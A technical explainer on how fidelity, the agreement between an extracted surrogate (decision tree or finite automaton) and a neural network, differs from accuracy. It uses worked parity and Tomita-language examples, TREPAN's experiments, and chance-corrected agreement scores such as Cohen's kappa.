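# Agreement-based fidelity in rule and automaton extraction from recurrent networks

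## What does an agreement score compare?

Rule extraction means building a simpler model, such as a decision tree, a set of if-then rules or a finite automaton, that imitates a trained neural network. The simpler model is useful because a person can read it, whereas what the network has learned is spread across many numerical weights. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, dates the field to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant extracted propositional rules from a simple network to explain an expert system's inferences. By the early 1990s, researchers were extracting automata from recurrent networks, which process sequences.

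Anyone who extracts such a model needs some evidence that it behaves like the network. The usual evidence is an agreement score, known in the literature as *fidelity*. The researcher runs both models on the same test inputs and reports how often they give the same answer. The score is easy to misread because it compares only two of the three things involved. The *ground truth* is the set of correct labels, or the true language, that the network had to learn. (A language here is a set of strings, and a network learns it by learning to accept those strings and reject all others.) The *network* is the trained model that someone wants to explain. The *surrogate* is the simpler model extracted to imitate it. Fidelity compares only the surrogate and the network, so a surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a network that is wrong half the time.

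### The network and the automaton

A recurrent network takes in a string one symbol at a time. From each symbol to the next it carries a list of numbers, its *hidden state*. In the notation of van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, two functions do all the work:

h_t = f_h(h_{t−1}, x_t)

y_t = f_y(h_t)

The function f_h combines the previous hidden state with the current symbol x_t to give the new hidden state, and f_y turns a hidden state into an output. To classify the string 101, the network starts from a fixed vector h_0, computes h_1 from h_0 and the symbol 1, then h_2 from h_1 and 0, then h_3 from h_2 and 1, and applies f_y to h_3 to get "accept" or "reject". Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, defines these networks similarly and leaves out the weights. Most extraction methods only need to observe which vector follows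 which, and what output each vector gives.

A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) has the same overall structure but only finitely many states. One is the start state, and some are accepting states. Each pair of state and symbol has exactly one successor state. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol.

An automaton with two states can recognise the strings with an odd number of 1s. It starts in the state Even and accepts a string if it ends in the other state, Odd. It switches states when it reads a 1 and stays where it is when it reads a 0. On 101 it goes from Even to Odd, stays in Odd, and returns to Even, so it rejects the string, which has two 1s.

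A network can learn to compute the same thing. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent network, whose hidden state is a list of 100 numbers, on this parity task with all strings up to length 10. At each stage of training, they extracted an automaton by treating every distinct hidden vector as a state. The automaton first grew into a tree that fitted the training strings. Its states then merged until only finitely many remained, and at that point the network also answered correctly on strings far longer than any it had trained on.

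Most extraction methods group nearby hidden vectors, since these may not coincide exactly. Jacobsson describes a common procedure that divides the space of hidden states into finitely many regions (*quantisation*), feeds the network strings, records the moves between regions as an automaton with one state per region, and reduces that automaton to its smallest equivalent form. Grouping loses information because two hidden vectors in one region may move to different regions on the same symbol, while a DFA must have a single successor for both. The surrogate can then make errors that the network does not, so its agreement with the network has to be measured.

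### Three scores from eight strings

Let X be a set of test strings, and write T(x), N(x) and S(x) for the labels that the ground truth, the network and the surrogate give to a string x. Then:

accuracy of the network = (number of x in X with N(x) = T(x)) / |X|

accuracy of the surrogate = (number of x in X with S(x) = T(x)) / |X|

fidelity = (number of x in X with S(x) = N(x)) / |X|

Zhou equivalently defines fidelity as one minus the probability that the rules and the network differ on a test example. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) count the strings that both models put in each class, then divide the total by the size of the test set, which gives the same number. One minus fidelity is the *disagreement rate*. Both are relative to an *input distribution*, the probability distribution from which the test strings came.

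A paper's fidelity formula can count disagreements even when its reported scores count agreements. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) defines fidelity as the sum of |R(x) − A(x)| over the test inputs, where R is the network and A the automaton. With labels of 0 and 1, that sum counts disagreements, so a perfect surrogate would score 0. But the paper's results table gives 100 for its best surrogates, which only makes sense as a percentage of agreements.

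The three scores can differ even in a toy case. Suppose the ground truth is the parity language above, the test set is all eight strings of length three, and the network wrongly rejects 111. Suppose also that the extracted two-state automaton has one wrong arrow, so that reading a 1 in Odd leads back to Odd. This surrogate accepts every string that contains a 1.

| String | Ground truth | Network | Surrogate | Network correct? | Surrogate correct? | Surrogate agrees with network? |
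|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | reject | reject | reject | yes | yes | yes |
| 001 | accept | accept | accept | yes | yes | yes |
| 010 | accept | accept | accept | yes | yes | yes |
| 011 | reject | reject | accept | yes | no | no |
| 100 | accept | accept | accept | yes | yes | yes |
| 101 | reject | reject | accept | yes | no | no |
| 110 | reject | reject | accept | yes | no | no |
| 111 | accept | reject | accept | no | yes | no |
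| Score | | | | 7/8 = 87.5% | 5/8 = 62.5% | 4/8 = 50% |

The last string is the odd one. The surrogate labels 111 correctly, and this lowers its fidelity, because the network gets that string wrong.

One way to improve the surrogate is to repair the arrow, which gives the true parity automaton, with 100% accuracy and 87.5% fidelity. Another is to replace the surrogate with a three-state automaton that accepts exactly the strings with a single 1. This automaton matches the network on all eight strings, so its fidelity is 100%, but its accuracy is 87.5%.

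### The Tomita languages

Many experiments on automaton extraction use the same seven small languages over the symbols 0 and 1, which come from Tomita (1982), *Dynamic Construction of Finite Automata from Examples Using Hill-Climbing*. Tomita's problem, which did not involve neural networks, was to find an automaton that accepts all the given example strings from a language and rejects all the given strings outside it. Tomita's method refined a candidate automaton step by step.

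The table below gives the usual definitions. The counts in the last two columns follow directly from them.

| No. | Strings in the language | States in the smallest DFA | Accepted strings of length 10 (out of 1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s followed directly by an odd run of 0s | 5 | 312 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 | 504 |
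| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | 512 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | 342 |
| 7 | a run of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any run may be empty) | 5 | 176 |

Published state counts vary a little. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a range of three to six states, whereas *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) puts the largest at five, as the table does. Slimi and colleagues report automata with one state fewer for languages 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 because they leave out the dead state, from which no continuation can lead to acceptance. The definitions also vary. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) writes the languages with the letters a and b, and if a stands for 1, as its first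 language suggests, its fourth language forbids 111 instead of 000.

The last column matters more for agreement scores. A surrogate that rejects every string is right on 1,023 of the 1,024 strings of length 10 for language 1, an accuracy of 99.9%. On language 5, the same surrogate is right half the time at length 10 and always right at odd lengths, because two even counts can't add up to an odd length.

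The languages are still used well outside extraction. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) tests language models on languages 3 and 7, and *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) simulates the automata to generate its sequences. The languages are particularly useful for studying extraction because the correct DFA is known, as Wang and colleagues explain in the comparative study. With real-world data, it may be unclear what the correct automaton is, or whether one exists. But the automata for these languages are very small, so success on them is weak evidence about anything larger.

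### Two reasons to extract

Which of the two improved surrogates in the parity example is better depends on the purpose of the extraction. Zhou argued in 2004 that the field had confused two goals. The prevailing framework, due to Andrews and colleagues, graded extracted rules on fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency (whether rules from different training sessions classify alike), as if all four were always desirable. Zhou proposed that someone who wants an accurate and readable classifier, and uses the network only as a tool for getting one, should drop fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should keep fidelity and drop accuracy. In the second case, Zhou thinks it undesirable for the rules to be more accurate than the network, because such rules do not show how the network works. For example, the repaired parity automaton solves the task correctly, but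 a person using it to debug the network would not learn that the network fails on 111.

Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, distinguishes two purposes for extracting automata in particular. The theoretical purpose is to find out how different kinds of recurrent network represent a language internally. The practical purpose is to obtain a good symbolic approximation for uses such as model checking, the automatic verification of finite-state systems. Marzouk's measures differ accordingly. To judge how well a DFA approximates the network, the researcher compares the two on strings drawn uniformly at random, preferably from a larger range of lengths than the extraction used. To judge whether extraction recovers the target language, the researcher trains and extracts many times and reports the *success rate*, the share of runs in which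 the extracted DFA is equivalent to the correct one.

A success rate measures training and extraction together, while fidelity measures only extraction. Marzouk likens the experiment to an encoder and a decoder, in which training encodes the language into a network, extraction decodes the network into a DFA, and information is lost along the way. If the wrong automaton comes out, the network may never have learned the language, or the extraction may have distorted what it did learn.

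Readers can therefore tell a study's purpose from the scores it reports, whatever its title. The comparative study by Wang and colleagues evaluates extraction by the extracted DFA's accuracy on the grammar's test set and by the success rate. Neither measure uses the network's own labels, so together they show how often training followed by extraction produces the right automaton, but not how closely any extracted DFA resembles its network. The verification paper from the same year adds fidelity as a third measure.

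Some tasks have no correct automaton to recover, so a success rate makes no sense for them. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) extracts automata with a small memory for data values from several networks, one of which classifies handwritten digits by reading each image as a sequence of average row brightnesses. Fidelity still makes sense for this task, and so does accuracy, because the digits have correct labels.

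Label agreement is only partial evidence of how the network works, even when understanding the network is the only aim. Automata with very different sets of states can accept the same strings, so a surrogate may match every label without its states corresponding to anything in the network. *Next-state agreement* is the share of steps on which the surrogate's predicted next state matches the state assigned to the network's next hidden vector.

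The choice between accuracy and fidelity long went unnoticed because the networks made so few errors. Jacobsson, reviewing extraction from recurrent networks in the mid-2000s, found no study that had tested fidelity separately from accuracy, and noted that the two differ very little when a network has mastered its task. Networks in later experiments had often mastered their tasks too. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, every network trained on a Tomita language reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings, except the one for language 6, which reached 99.94%. Wang and colleagues remark that when a network and its surrogate both label a whole test set correctly, fidelity on that set is trivially 1.

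## How did TREPAN use agreement to explain a network?

An agreement score is more informative when the network makes mistakes. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) worked with networks that got between 5.9% and 15.5% of their test examples wrong. These were feedforward networks, which take in a fixed list of features all at once instead of reading a sequence. One of them predicted the party of a member of Congress from 15 features of their voting record. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, turns a trained network into a decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of tests. The input starts at the top node, follows the branch that matches each test's outcome, and ends at a leaf, which carries a class label.

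Craven and Shavlik treated extraction as a learning problem in which the network supplies the labels. An ordinary tree-learning program has only a fixed set of labelled examples, but TREPAN can generate a new input at any time and run the network on it to get a label. The network is called an *oracle*, and each request for a label is a *query*. TREPAN never inspects the network's weights, so it also works on other classifiers that are hard to interpret.

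Researchers still turn networks into small trees. *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden* (2026) converts a neural policy, which chooses what to measure, into one shallow tree per measurement period. Experts can follow these trees by hand.

### The criteria of 1995

TREPAN appeared around the same time as *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), which proposed what became the standard taxonomy for judging rule-extraction methods. As Zhou summarises it, *decompositional* methods extract rules for each unit in the network and combine them, *pedagogical* methods treat the network as opaque and relate its inputs directly to its outputs, and *eclectic* methods mix the two. TREPAN is pedagogical. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) later extended the taxonomy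 to recurrent networks, with a "compositional" category mainly for methods that extract automata.

The same survey is the source of the four measures of rule quality that Zhou later questioned: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each rule. Craven and Shavlik reported all of these measures except consistency. For comprehensibility, they counted the tests in a tree and the symbols in those tests, assuming that smaller trees are easier to understand.

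### Growing the tree

TREPAN builds a tree as follows:

1. Run the network on every training example and replace the example's label with the network's answer.
2. Start with a tree that is a single leaf.
3. Pick the leaf that accounts for the most disagreement between tree and network.
4. Generate extra inputs that would reach this leaf, and use the network to label them.
5. Replace the leaf with a test that separates the network's labels well.
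6. Check each new branch. If the network gives nearly all inputs there the same label, the branch ends in a permanent leaf. Otherwise its leaf becomes a candidate for further splitting.
7. Repeat from the third step until the tree reaches its size limit or no candidates remain.

The relabelling makes the network the target. If the network misclassifies a training example, TREPAN tries to reproduce the error.

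To pick a leaf, TREPAN computes a score for each candidate n:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at n, and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those on which tree and network agree. Suppose that a half-grown tree has three candidate leaves and that 1,000 inputs pass through it:

| Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Disagreements | reach(n) | 1 − fidelity(n) | f(n) |
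|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| B | 300 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| C | 100 | 45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.045 |

TREPAN expands leaf B first. Leaf C has the lowest fidelity, but so few inputs reach it that eliminating all its disagreements with the network would improve the tree's overall fidelity less than doing the same at B. The three scores add up to 0.135, which is the disagreement rate of the whole tree, so the tree's fidelity is 86.5%.

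Suppose B predicts "yes", and the network answers "yes" on 240 of B's inputs and "no" on the other 60. A new test sends 240 inputs to the left, where the network answers "yes" on 230, and 60 to the right, where it answers "no" on 50. The left leaf predicts "yes" and the right leaf predicts "no", so each disagrees with the network on ten inputs. The tree's fidelity rises to 90.5%, and TREPAN expands C next.

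Craven's 1996 doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, describes a fuller version of the algorithm and compares it with a variant that grows the tree one whole level at a time. At a given tree size, the two had about the same fidelity on all six classification tasks. The main benefit of expanding the best leaf first was that a user could stop at any size.

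### Tests and leaves

Each test in the tree is an *m-of-n* expression, which holds when at least m of its n conditions hold. For example, 2-of-{a, not b, c} holds if any two of the three conditions are true. TREPAN starts from the best single condition and tries adding others, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. From the condition a, it can move to 1-of-{a, b}, which means "a or b", or to 2-of-{a, b}, which means "a and b". TREPAN uses fidelity to choose which node to split, but it chooses the test for that node using a standard measure of how well the test separates the classes the network assigns.

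A single m-of-n test can combine many conditions. On a task of recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that help switch genes on), Craven found that trees with just one such test had higher fidelity than much larger trees of one-feature tests. But the full promoter trees in the thesis averaged 11.7 tests and 105.5 feature references, or about nine conditions per test. Such trees are probably not easy to read, even if they have few nodes.

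A branch ends in a permanent leaf when it passes a confidence test. Let p_c be the share of inputs at the node that belong to the most common class, according to the network. TREPAN keeps making queries until

prob(p_c < 1 − ε) < δ

and Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05. Roughly, TREPAN needs 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs at the node get the same label. The thesis gives a formula for the number of inputs this takes if the network labels all of them alike: z²(1 − ε)/ε, where z is about 1.645 for 95% confidence. With ε at 0.05 that comes to 52 inputs. Many of those inputs are ones that TREPAN has generated, so the confidence depends on how it generates them.

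### Generated inputs and real ones

Ordinary tree learners run short of data as they go deeper, because each split divides the examples among more branches. TREPAN makes up the shortfall with queries, so that it considers at least 1,000 inputs before choosing any test.

TREPAN generates these inputs one feature at a time, from each feature's *marginal distribution*, which is how often each value occurs regardless of the other features. For discrete features, TREPAN counts frequencies in the training data; for continuous ones, it fits a smooth curve. The inputs must also satisfy every test on the path to the node. For example, if an input reaches a node only when x₁ is true and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is true, TREPAN generates only inputs that meet both conditions.

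Apart from these constraints, TREPAN ignores correlations between features. Suppose that two yes/no features always have the same value in real data, and that each is "yes" half the time. TREPAN draws them separately at the top of the tree, so they differ in half of its generated inputs. A tree that disagrees with the network only when the features differ has 50% fidelity on generated inputs and 100% on real ones. TREPAN might then use several of its few splits to fix disagreements that never occur on real inputs. Measuring fidelity on generated inputs can also overstate it. If the tree disagrees with the network only when both features are "yes", its fidelity is 75% on generated inputs and 50% on real ones.

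TREPAN uses fidelity for two purposes, with different inputs. While the tree is growing, fidelity(n) guides the search, and TREPAN estimates it from both training examples and generated inputs. Once the tree is complete, the researchers report its fidelity on real, held-out test examples. Craven chose these because the extraction has not used them and because they occur as often in the test set as they do in the domain. A high estimate during the search therefore doesn't guarantee a high final score.

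In one task from Craven's thesis, generated inputs lowered TREPAN's fidelity. The task was to diagnose faults in local telephone lines, where the features have many known dependencies. TREPAN's trees reached 89.3% fidelity on the test examples with generated inputs, and over 95% when Craven used only the training data. Craven attributes the difference to the generator, which he says ignored the dependencies and produced misleading samples.

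Generated inputs still helped on three of the six tasks (heart disease, promoters and the stress patterns of English words), where fidelity was clearly lower without them. They made little difference on two others. Drawing inputs uniformly, so that every possible input is equally likely, did worse than using the marginals on three tasks, and far worse on the telephone data. Craven tried to capture some of the correlations by re-estimating the marginals from the training examples at individual nodes, but this made almost no difference to fidelity. So queries help when the generated inputs resemble real ones, and using the marginals alone can't ensure that.

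Some later work reports fidelity on both uniformly drawn inputs and test data. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), which covers methods for copying a classifier through queries, gives the two scores in separate columns.

### The four data sets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four real-world tasks. They limited each tree to 15 internal nodes, the number in a complete binary tree of depth four. Each network had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units.

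For three of the tasks they used ten-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the examples into ten parts, training the network and extracting the tree with nine of them, testing on the tenth, and repeating until every part has served as the test set. For the protein-coding task they used four parts. According to the thesis, sequences from the same or similar genes had to stay in the same part, since otherwise near-copies of the test sequences could appear in the training data.

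| Task | Examples | Features | Fidelity on test examples | Average number of tests in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose heart disease | 303 | 13 | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Recognise promoters in DNA | 468 | 57 | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Recognise protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 64 | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Predict party from votes in Congress | 435 | 15 | 95.9% | 11.2 |

Craven and Shavlik describe the trees as close approximations to their networks. That seems fair for three of the tasks but generous for the promoters, where fidelity was 85.7%, so tree and network disagreed on about 67 of the 468 sequences. Craven suggests that decision trees are a poor fit for this task because the networks give significant weight to many of the 57 features. In the thesis, he allowed up to 31 tests per tree and used at least 10,000 inputs for each decision, but promoter fidelity was still only 89.1%.

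Other methods can avoid the gap. *NN2Rules* (2022) breaks a network down completely into a list of rules, which has 100% fidelity by construction. The full list can be long, so the method also offers a shorter one with lower fidelity. On most data sets, even the shorter list agreed with the network more often than TREPAN's tree did.

### The exchange-rate network

Craven and Shavlik later applied TREPAN to a network that other researchers had built to predict the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark. They published the work as *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, and Craven's thesis gives the details. Although the data were a time series, the network was not recurrent. Its inputs were 69 features that summarised past prices and other financial data, and training had pruned its connections to all but 20 of them. The network predicted the size of the next day's change, but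 TREPAN predicted only whether the network would forecast a rise or a fall.

The resulting tree had five tests. On the last 216 trading days, which the researchers had set aside, it got the direction right 60.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the network and 52.8% for the rule that tomorrow's move will repeat today's. With so few days, none of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level.

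Fidelity was only about 80%, even though the tree was almost as accurate as the network. The network was right on 133 days and the tree on 131, but they disagreed on about 43 days. Exactly one of them was right on each of those days, so each must have been right on about half of them. The tree's first test alone brought fidelity close to 80%, and adding more tests barely changed it.

Craven nevertheless argues that the tree had captured most of what the network had learned. When Craven simulated trading on each model's predictions, the two profit curves stayed close together throughout the test period, probably because many of the network's forecasts were close to zero. A tiny forecast rise and a tiny forecast fall count as a full disagreement, even though the network's output barely differs between them.

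Another experiment in the thesis supports this more directly than the profit curves do. Craven extracted a four-test tree from a network that controls lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, and the tree chose the same action as the network in about 90% of situations. The network gives one numerical value to stopping at a floor and another to continuing, and in most situations where the tree chose differently, the two values were nearly equal.

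## How does fidelity to the network differ from accuracy on the true labels?

Fidelity and accuracy are fractions of the same test inputs, so each limits the values the other can take. In a two-class task, the network's accuracy, the surrogate's accuracy and the fidelity together determine how many of the network's errors the surrogate repeats.

### Four kinds of test input

Let a be the network's accuracy, b the surrogate's accuracy and f the fidelity, all measured on the same test set and written as fractions. Every test input belongs to one row of this table:

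| Who is right? | Do the two models agree? | Share of test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | (f + a + b − 1)/2 |
| Neither | yes | (1 + f − a − b)/2 |
| Only the network | no | (1 + a − b − f)/2 |
| Only the surrogate | no | (1 + b − a − f)/2 |

With two classes there is only one wrong answer to each input, so two models that are both wrong must agree. The disagreements, 1 − f, are therefore exactly the inputs on which one model is right and the other wrong. Adding a and b counts each of these inputs once and each input that both models get right twice:

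a + b = 2 × (both right) + (1 − f)

Rearranging this gives the first row, and subtraction gives the others. In the eight-string parity example, a was 7/8, b was 5/8 and f was 4/8. The formulas give 4/8 for "both right" and zero for "both wrong", which matches the count by hand.

None of the four shares can be negative, and that puts limits on fidelity:

|a + b − 1| ≤ f ≤ 1 − |a − b|

The upper limit holds because two models with different accuracies must disagree on at least enough examples to account for the difference. The lower limit holds because two models that are each right on most of the test set must both be right, and therefore agree, on some of the same examples. The faulty parity automaton was at the lower limit, so it agreed with its network as little as a surrogate with its accuracy could.

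With three or more classes, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Let d be the share of inputs on which this happens. The share that both get right becomes (f + a + b − 1 + d)/2, and the share on which they make the same error becomes (1 + f − a − b − d)/2. The upper limit on fidelity still holds, but the lower limit falls to a + b − 1, or to zero if that is negative. Published tables rarely give d, so the three scores usually yield only a range for each share. For example, the telephone-fault task in Craven's thesis has three classes. The model to be explained, which combines the predictions of several networks, was 65.3% accurate, the tree was 63.3% accurate, and fidelity was 89.3%. These scores imply only that the tree repeated between 75% and 87% of the model's errors.

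### How many errors TREPAN's trees repeat

The thesis lists two classes for each of the four tasks in Craven and Shavlik's original experiments, so the exact formulas apply. The first three columns of figures below are the published scores. The last two are calculated from them and do not appear in the paper.

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Both wrong | Share of the network's errors that the tree repeats |
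|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 13.90% | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 3.75% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 3.45% | 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 6.45% | 83% |

The last column varies far more than fidelity. The heart-disease and protein-coding trees differ by less than two points in fidelity, but the first repeats nine in ten of its network's errors and the second fewer than six in ten. The protein-coding tree is therefore a poor guide to where its network fails, despite its 92.4% fidelity.

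The promoter tree matches the true labels more often (87.6%) than it matches the network (85.7%). This happens whenever a surrogate corrects more of the network's errors than it repeats. But the network got only about 44 of the 468 sequences wrong, and the tree repeated about 18 of those errors. A 95% confidence interval for the repeated share runs from roughly 27% to 55%, so the true share could be above one half. In Craven's thesis, larger promoter trees had higher fidelity (89.1%) than accuracy (87.4%).

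Craven and Shavlik also trained ordinary decision trees directly on the true labels, using C4.5 and ID2-of-3. They reported how accurate these trees were but not how often they agreed with the network, which would have shown what TREPAN gained by querying it. However, the accuracies of a tree and the network limit how often the two can agree. On heart disease, the ordinary trees were only 71.0% and 74.6% accurate, so they can have agreed with the network on at most 86.5% and 90.1% of the examples. TREPAN's tree agreed with it on 94.1%, more than either ordinary tree could have. On promoters, C4.5's tree was 84.4% accurate, so its agreement with the network could have been anywhere from 75.0% to 93.8%. TREPAN's 85.7% falls inside that range, so the published scores don't establish that its tree was closer to the network than C4.5's was.

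### Nearly perfect networks

Two models that are each 99% accurate must agree on at least 98% of inputs, even if they have no errors in common. They agree on 98.02% if their errors are independent and on 100% if they make exactly the same errors. Shared errors can therefore raise fidelity by at most two percentage points. This range is wider at lower accuracies but still narrow. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, gives 90.5% as the agreement between two independent observers who are each 95% accurate.

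Fidelity is a weighted average:

f = a × (agreement where the network is right) + (1 − a) × (agreement where the network is wrong)

Where the network is right, agreeing with it is the same as being correct, so this part of fidelity is also part of the surrogate's accuracy. The two scores can differ only because of the inputs that the network gets wrong, and therefore by no more than the network's error rate:

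|f − b| ≤ 1 − a

This arithmetic explains Jacobsson's remark about networks that have mastered their tasks. For the Tomita network with 99.94% accuracy, any surrogate's fidelity and accuracy on the held-out strings differ by at most 0.06 percentage points, so reporting both adds almost no information.

Fidelity adds the most information beyond accuracy when the test set contains many inputs that the network misclassifies. A researcher can search for such inputs, or train the network on partly wrong labels so that it makes errors for the extracted rules or automaton to reproduce. A larger test set also helps, because a network that is 99% accurate makes only about ten errors on 1,000 strings.

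### Scores that isolate the errors

The simplest remedy is to report agreement on the network's errors separately, as in the last column of the TREPAN table. With two classes this is

(1 + f − a − b) / (2(1 − a))

The share of the network's errors that a surrogate repeats needs a baseline, because a surrogate that errs independently of the network would still repeat some of them by chance. The expected share is the surrogate's own error rate, 1 − b. For the promoter tree, that rate is 12.4%, so even its observed share of 40% is about three times what chance would produce.

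Another remedy is to correct the whole fidelity score for chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, did this to find out whether image-recognition networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures. They first calculated how often two models with accuracies a and b would both be right or both be wrong if their errors were independent:

e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

They then measured how far the observed overlap exceeds e, as a fraction of the most it could exceed it by. With two classes the observed overlap is simply the fidelity, so the score is

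κ = (f − e) / (1 − e)

This is Cohen's kappa, a long-established measure of agreement between raters, applied to whether each answer is correct. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. For the promoter tree, e is 80.5%, so two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach most of its 85.7% fidelity. Its kappa is about 0.27, compared with about 0.44 for the protein coding tree, 0.74 for the voting tree and 0.79 for the heart disease tree.

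Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain kappa by supposing that one model copies another's result with some probability and otherwise answers independently. Kappa equals the probability of copying if the two models are equally accurate, and otherwise has to be adjusted for the difference in accuracy. With that adjustment, the promoter tree behaves like a model that copies the network about 30% of the time, and the heart-disease tree like one that copies it about 85% of the time.

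Klein and colleagues also note that kappa is undefined if both models are perfect, and zero if exactly one is, however good the other is. It therefore can't be used for Tomita networks that make no errors on the test set. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) shows that a difference in accuracy also limits kappa. If two accuracies differ by g, kappa is at most (1 − g)²/(1 + g²), or 0.62 for a gap of 20 points. The limit is lower when both models are very accurate. A promoter tree with the published accuracy could not exceed 0.85, even if it repeated all the network's errors. Kappa is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 test items, so the difference in kappa between heart disease (303 examples) and voting (435) means little.

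For a perfect network, a researcher can instead apply kappa to the labels themselves, which is how it is normally used. For example, the first Tomita language contains only one of the 1,024 strings of length 10. One surrogate rejects every string, and another accepts the correct string and one wrong one. Each disagrees with a perfect network on a single string, so both have 99.9% fidelity, but label kappa is 0 for the first and 0.67 for the second. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes computing fidelity separately for each class when data are unbalanced. This shows the difference even more clearly, because on the one string that the network accepts, the first surrogate has 0% fidelity and the second has 100%.

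None of these scores shows whether a surrogate copied the network's errors or made the same ones by coincidence. Two models may fail on the same input because it is hard or because its label in the test set is wrong. Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks with different architectures made more similar errors than two people do, although none of the networks had been extracted from another. They treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence that two systems use the same strategy. A good control is to train a surrogate of the same type directly on the true labels and count how many of the network's errors it repeats.

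Shared accuracy can also inflate agreement between language models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when a model with public weights can stand in for one that outsiders can't inspect. They compared how strongly models favoured one answer over the other on yes/no questions. Llama 3-8B's and GPT-4o's preferences shared 66% of their variation. When the questions were split by true answer, the figure fell to 42% in one group and 35% in the other. Much of the agreement came from both models tending to favour the correct answer.

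### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

Zhou advises seeking accuracy when extracting rules "using" a network and fidelity when extracting them "for" a network, because the two goals can conflict. If an example that the network gets wrong is added to the test set, rules that give the network's answer lose accuracy, while rules that give the correct answer lose fidelity. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Zhou and colleagues had encountered it with an earlier algorithm, which produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one configuration, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy under another.

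The algebra confirms the argument and shows how far it reaches. For two classes,

f + b = 2 × (both right) + (1 − a) ≤ 1 + a

The sum of fidelity and accuracy reaches its maximum, 1 + a, where a is the network's accuracy, only if the surrogate is right wherever the network is right. At that point, any gain in fidelity lowers accuracy by the same amount. Below the maximum, the surrogate can improve both scores by fixing errors that the network does not make. TREPAN's promoter tree was well below the maximum, because it got 8.65% of the test examples wrong that the network got right. Correcting those errors would have raised the tree's fidelity to about 94% and its accuracy to about 96%, so the fidelity-accuracy dilemma is a minor concern for surrogates like this one.

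The larger trees in Craven's thesis illustrate both situations. On protein coding, fidelity and accuracy both rose by 1.7 points compared with the original table. The tree still repeated 58% of the network's errors, so the entire gain came from inputs that the network gets right. On promoters, fidelity rose by 3.4 points while accuracy fell by 0.2, because the larger trees repeated 59% of the network's errors instead of 40%.

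The calculation assumes that someone can change the surrogate's answer on one input at a time. In a small tree, changing one test affects many inputs at once, so correcting the answer on one input can introduce errors on others. Fidelity and accuracy may then conflict well before the surrogate reaches the maximum.

In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, Bewley defends Zhou and argues that the dilemma is worse for agents, whose actions affect what they encounter next. In one example, decision trees imitated car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the policy on over 99.9% of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. No bound of the kind above applies here, because success depends on the whole drive rather than the share of correct answers. A single different action can also take the car into situations that the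 test cases don't cover.

Fidelity can be a poor guide to performance even without such feedback. In classification, a surrogate's accuracy can fall below the network's by as much as the disagreement rate, which may be more than the network's advantage over a simple model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar case in predicting medical insurance costs, a task with numerical outputs. A linear surrogate explained 92% of the variance in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variance in the true costs. The network explained 87% of the variance in the true costs, and a linear model trained directly on the data explained 78%, so the directly trained model was a better readable predictor than the surrogate.

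Another of Eshbaugh's experiments used Californian house prices. A surrogate matched its network's predictions about equally well in middle-income areas and in the highest-income areas, which were absent from the training data. However, the surrogate was less accurate than the network on actual prices in the middle-income areas and more accurate in the highest-income areas.

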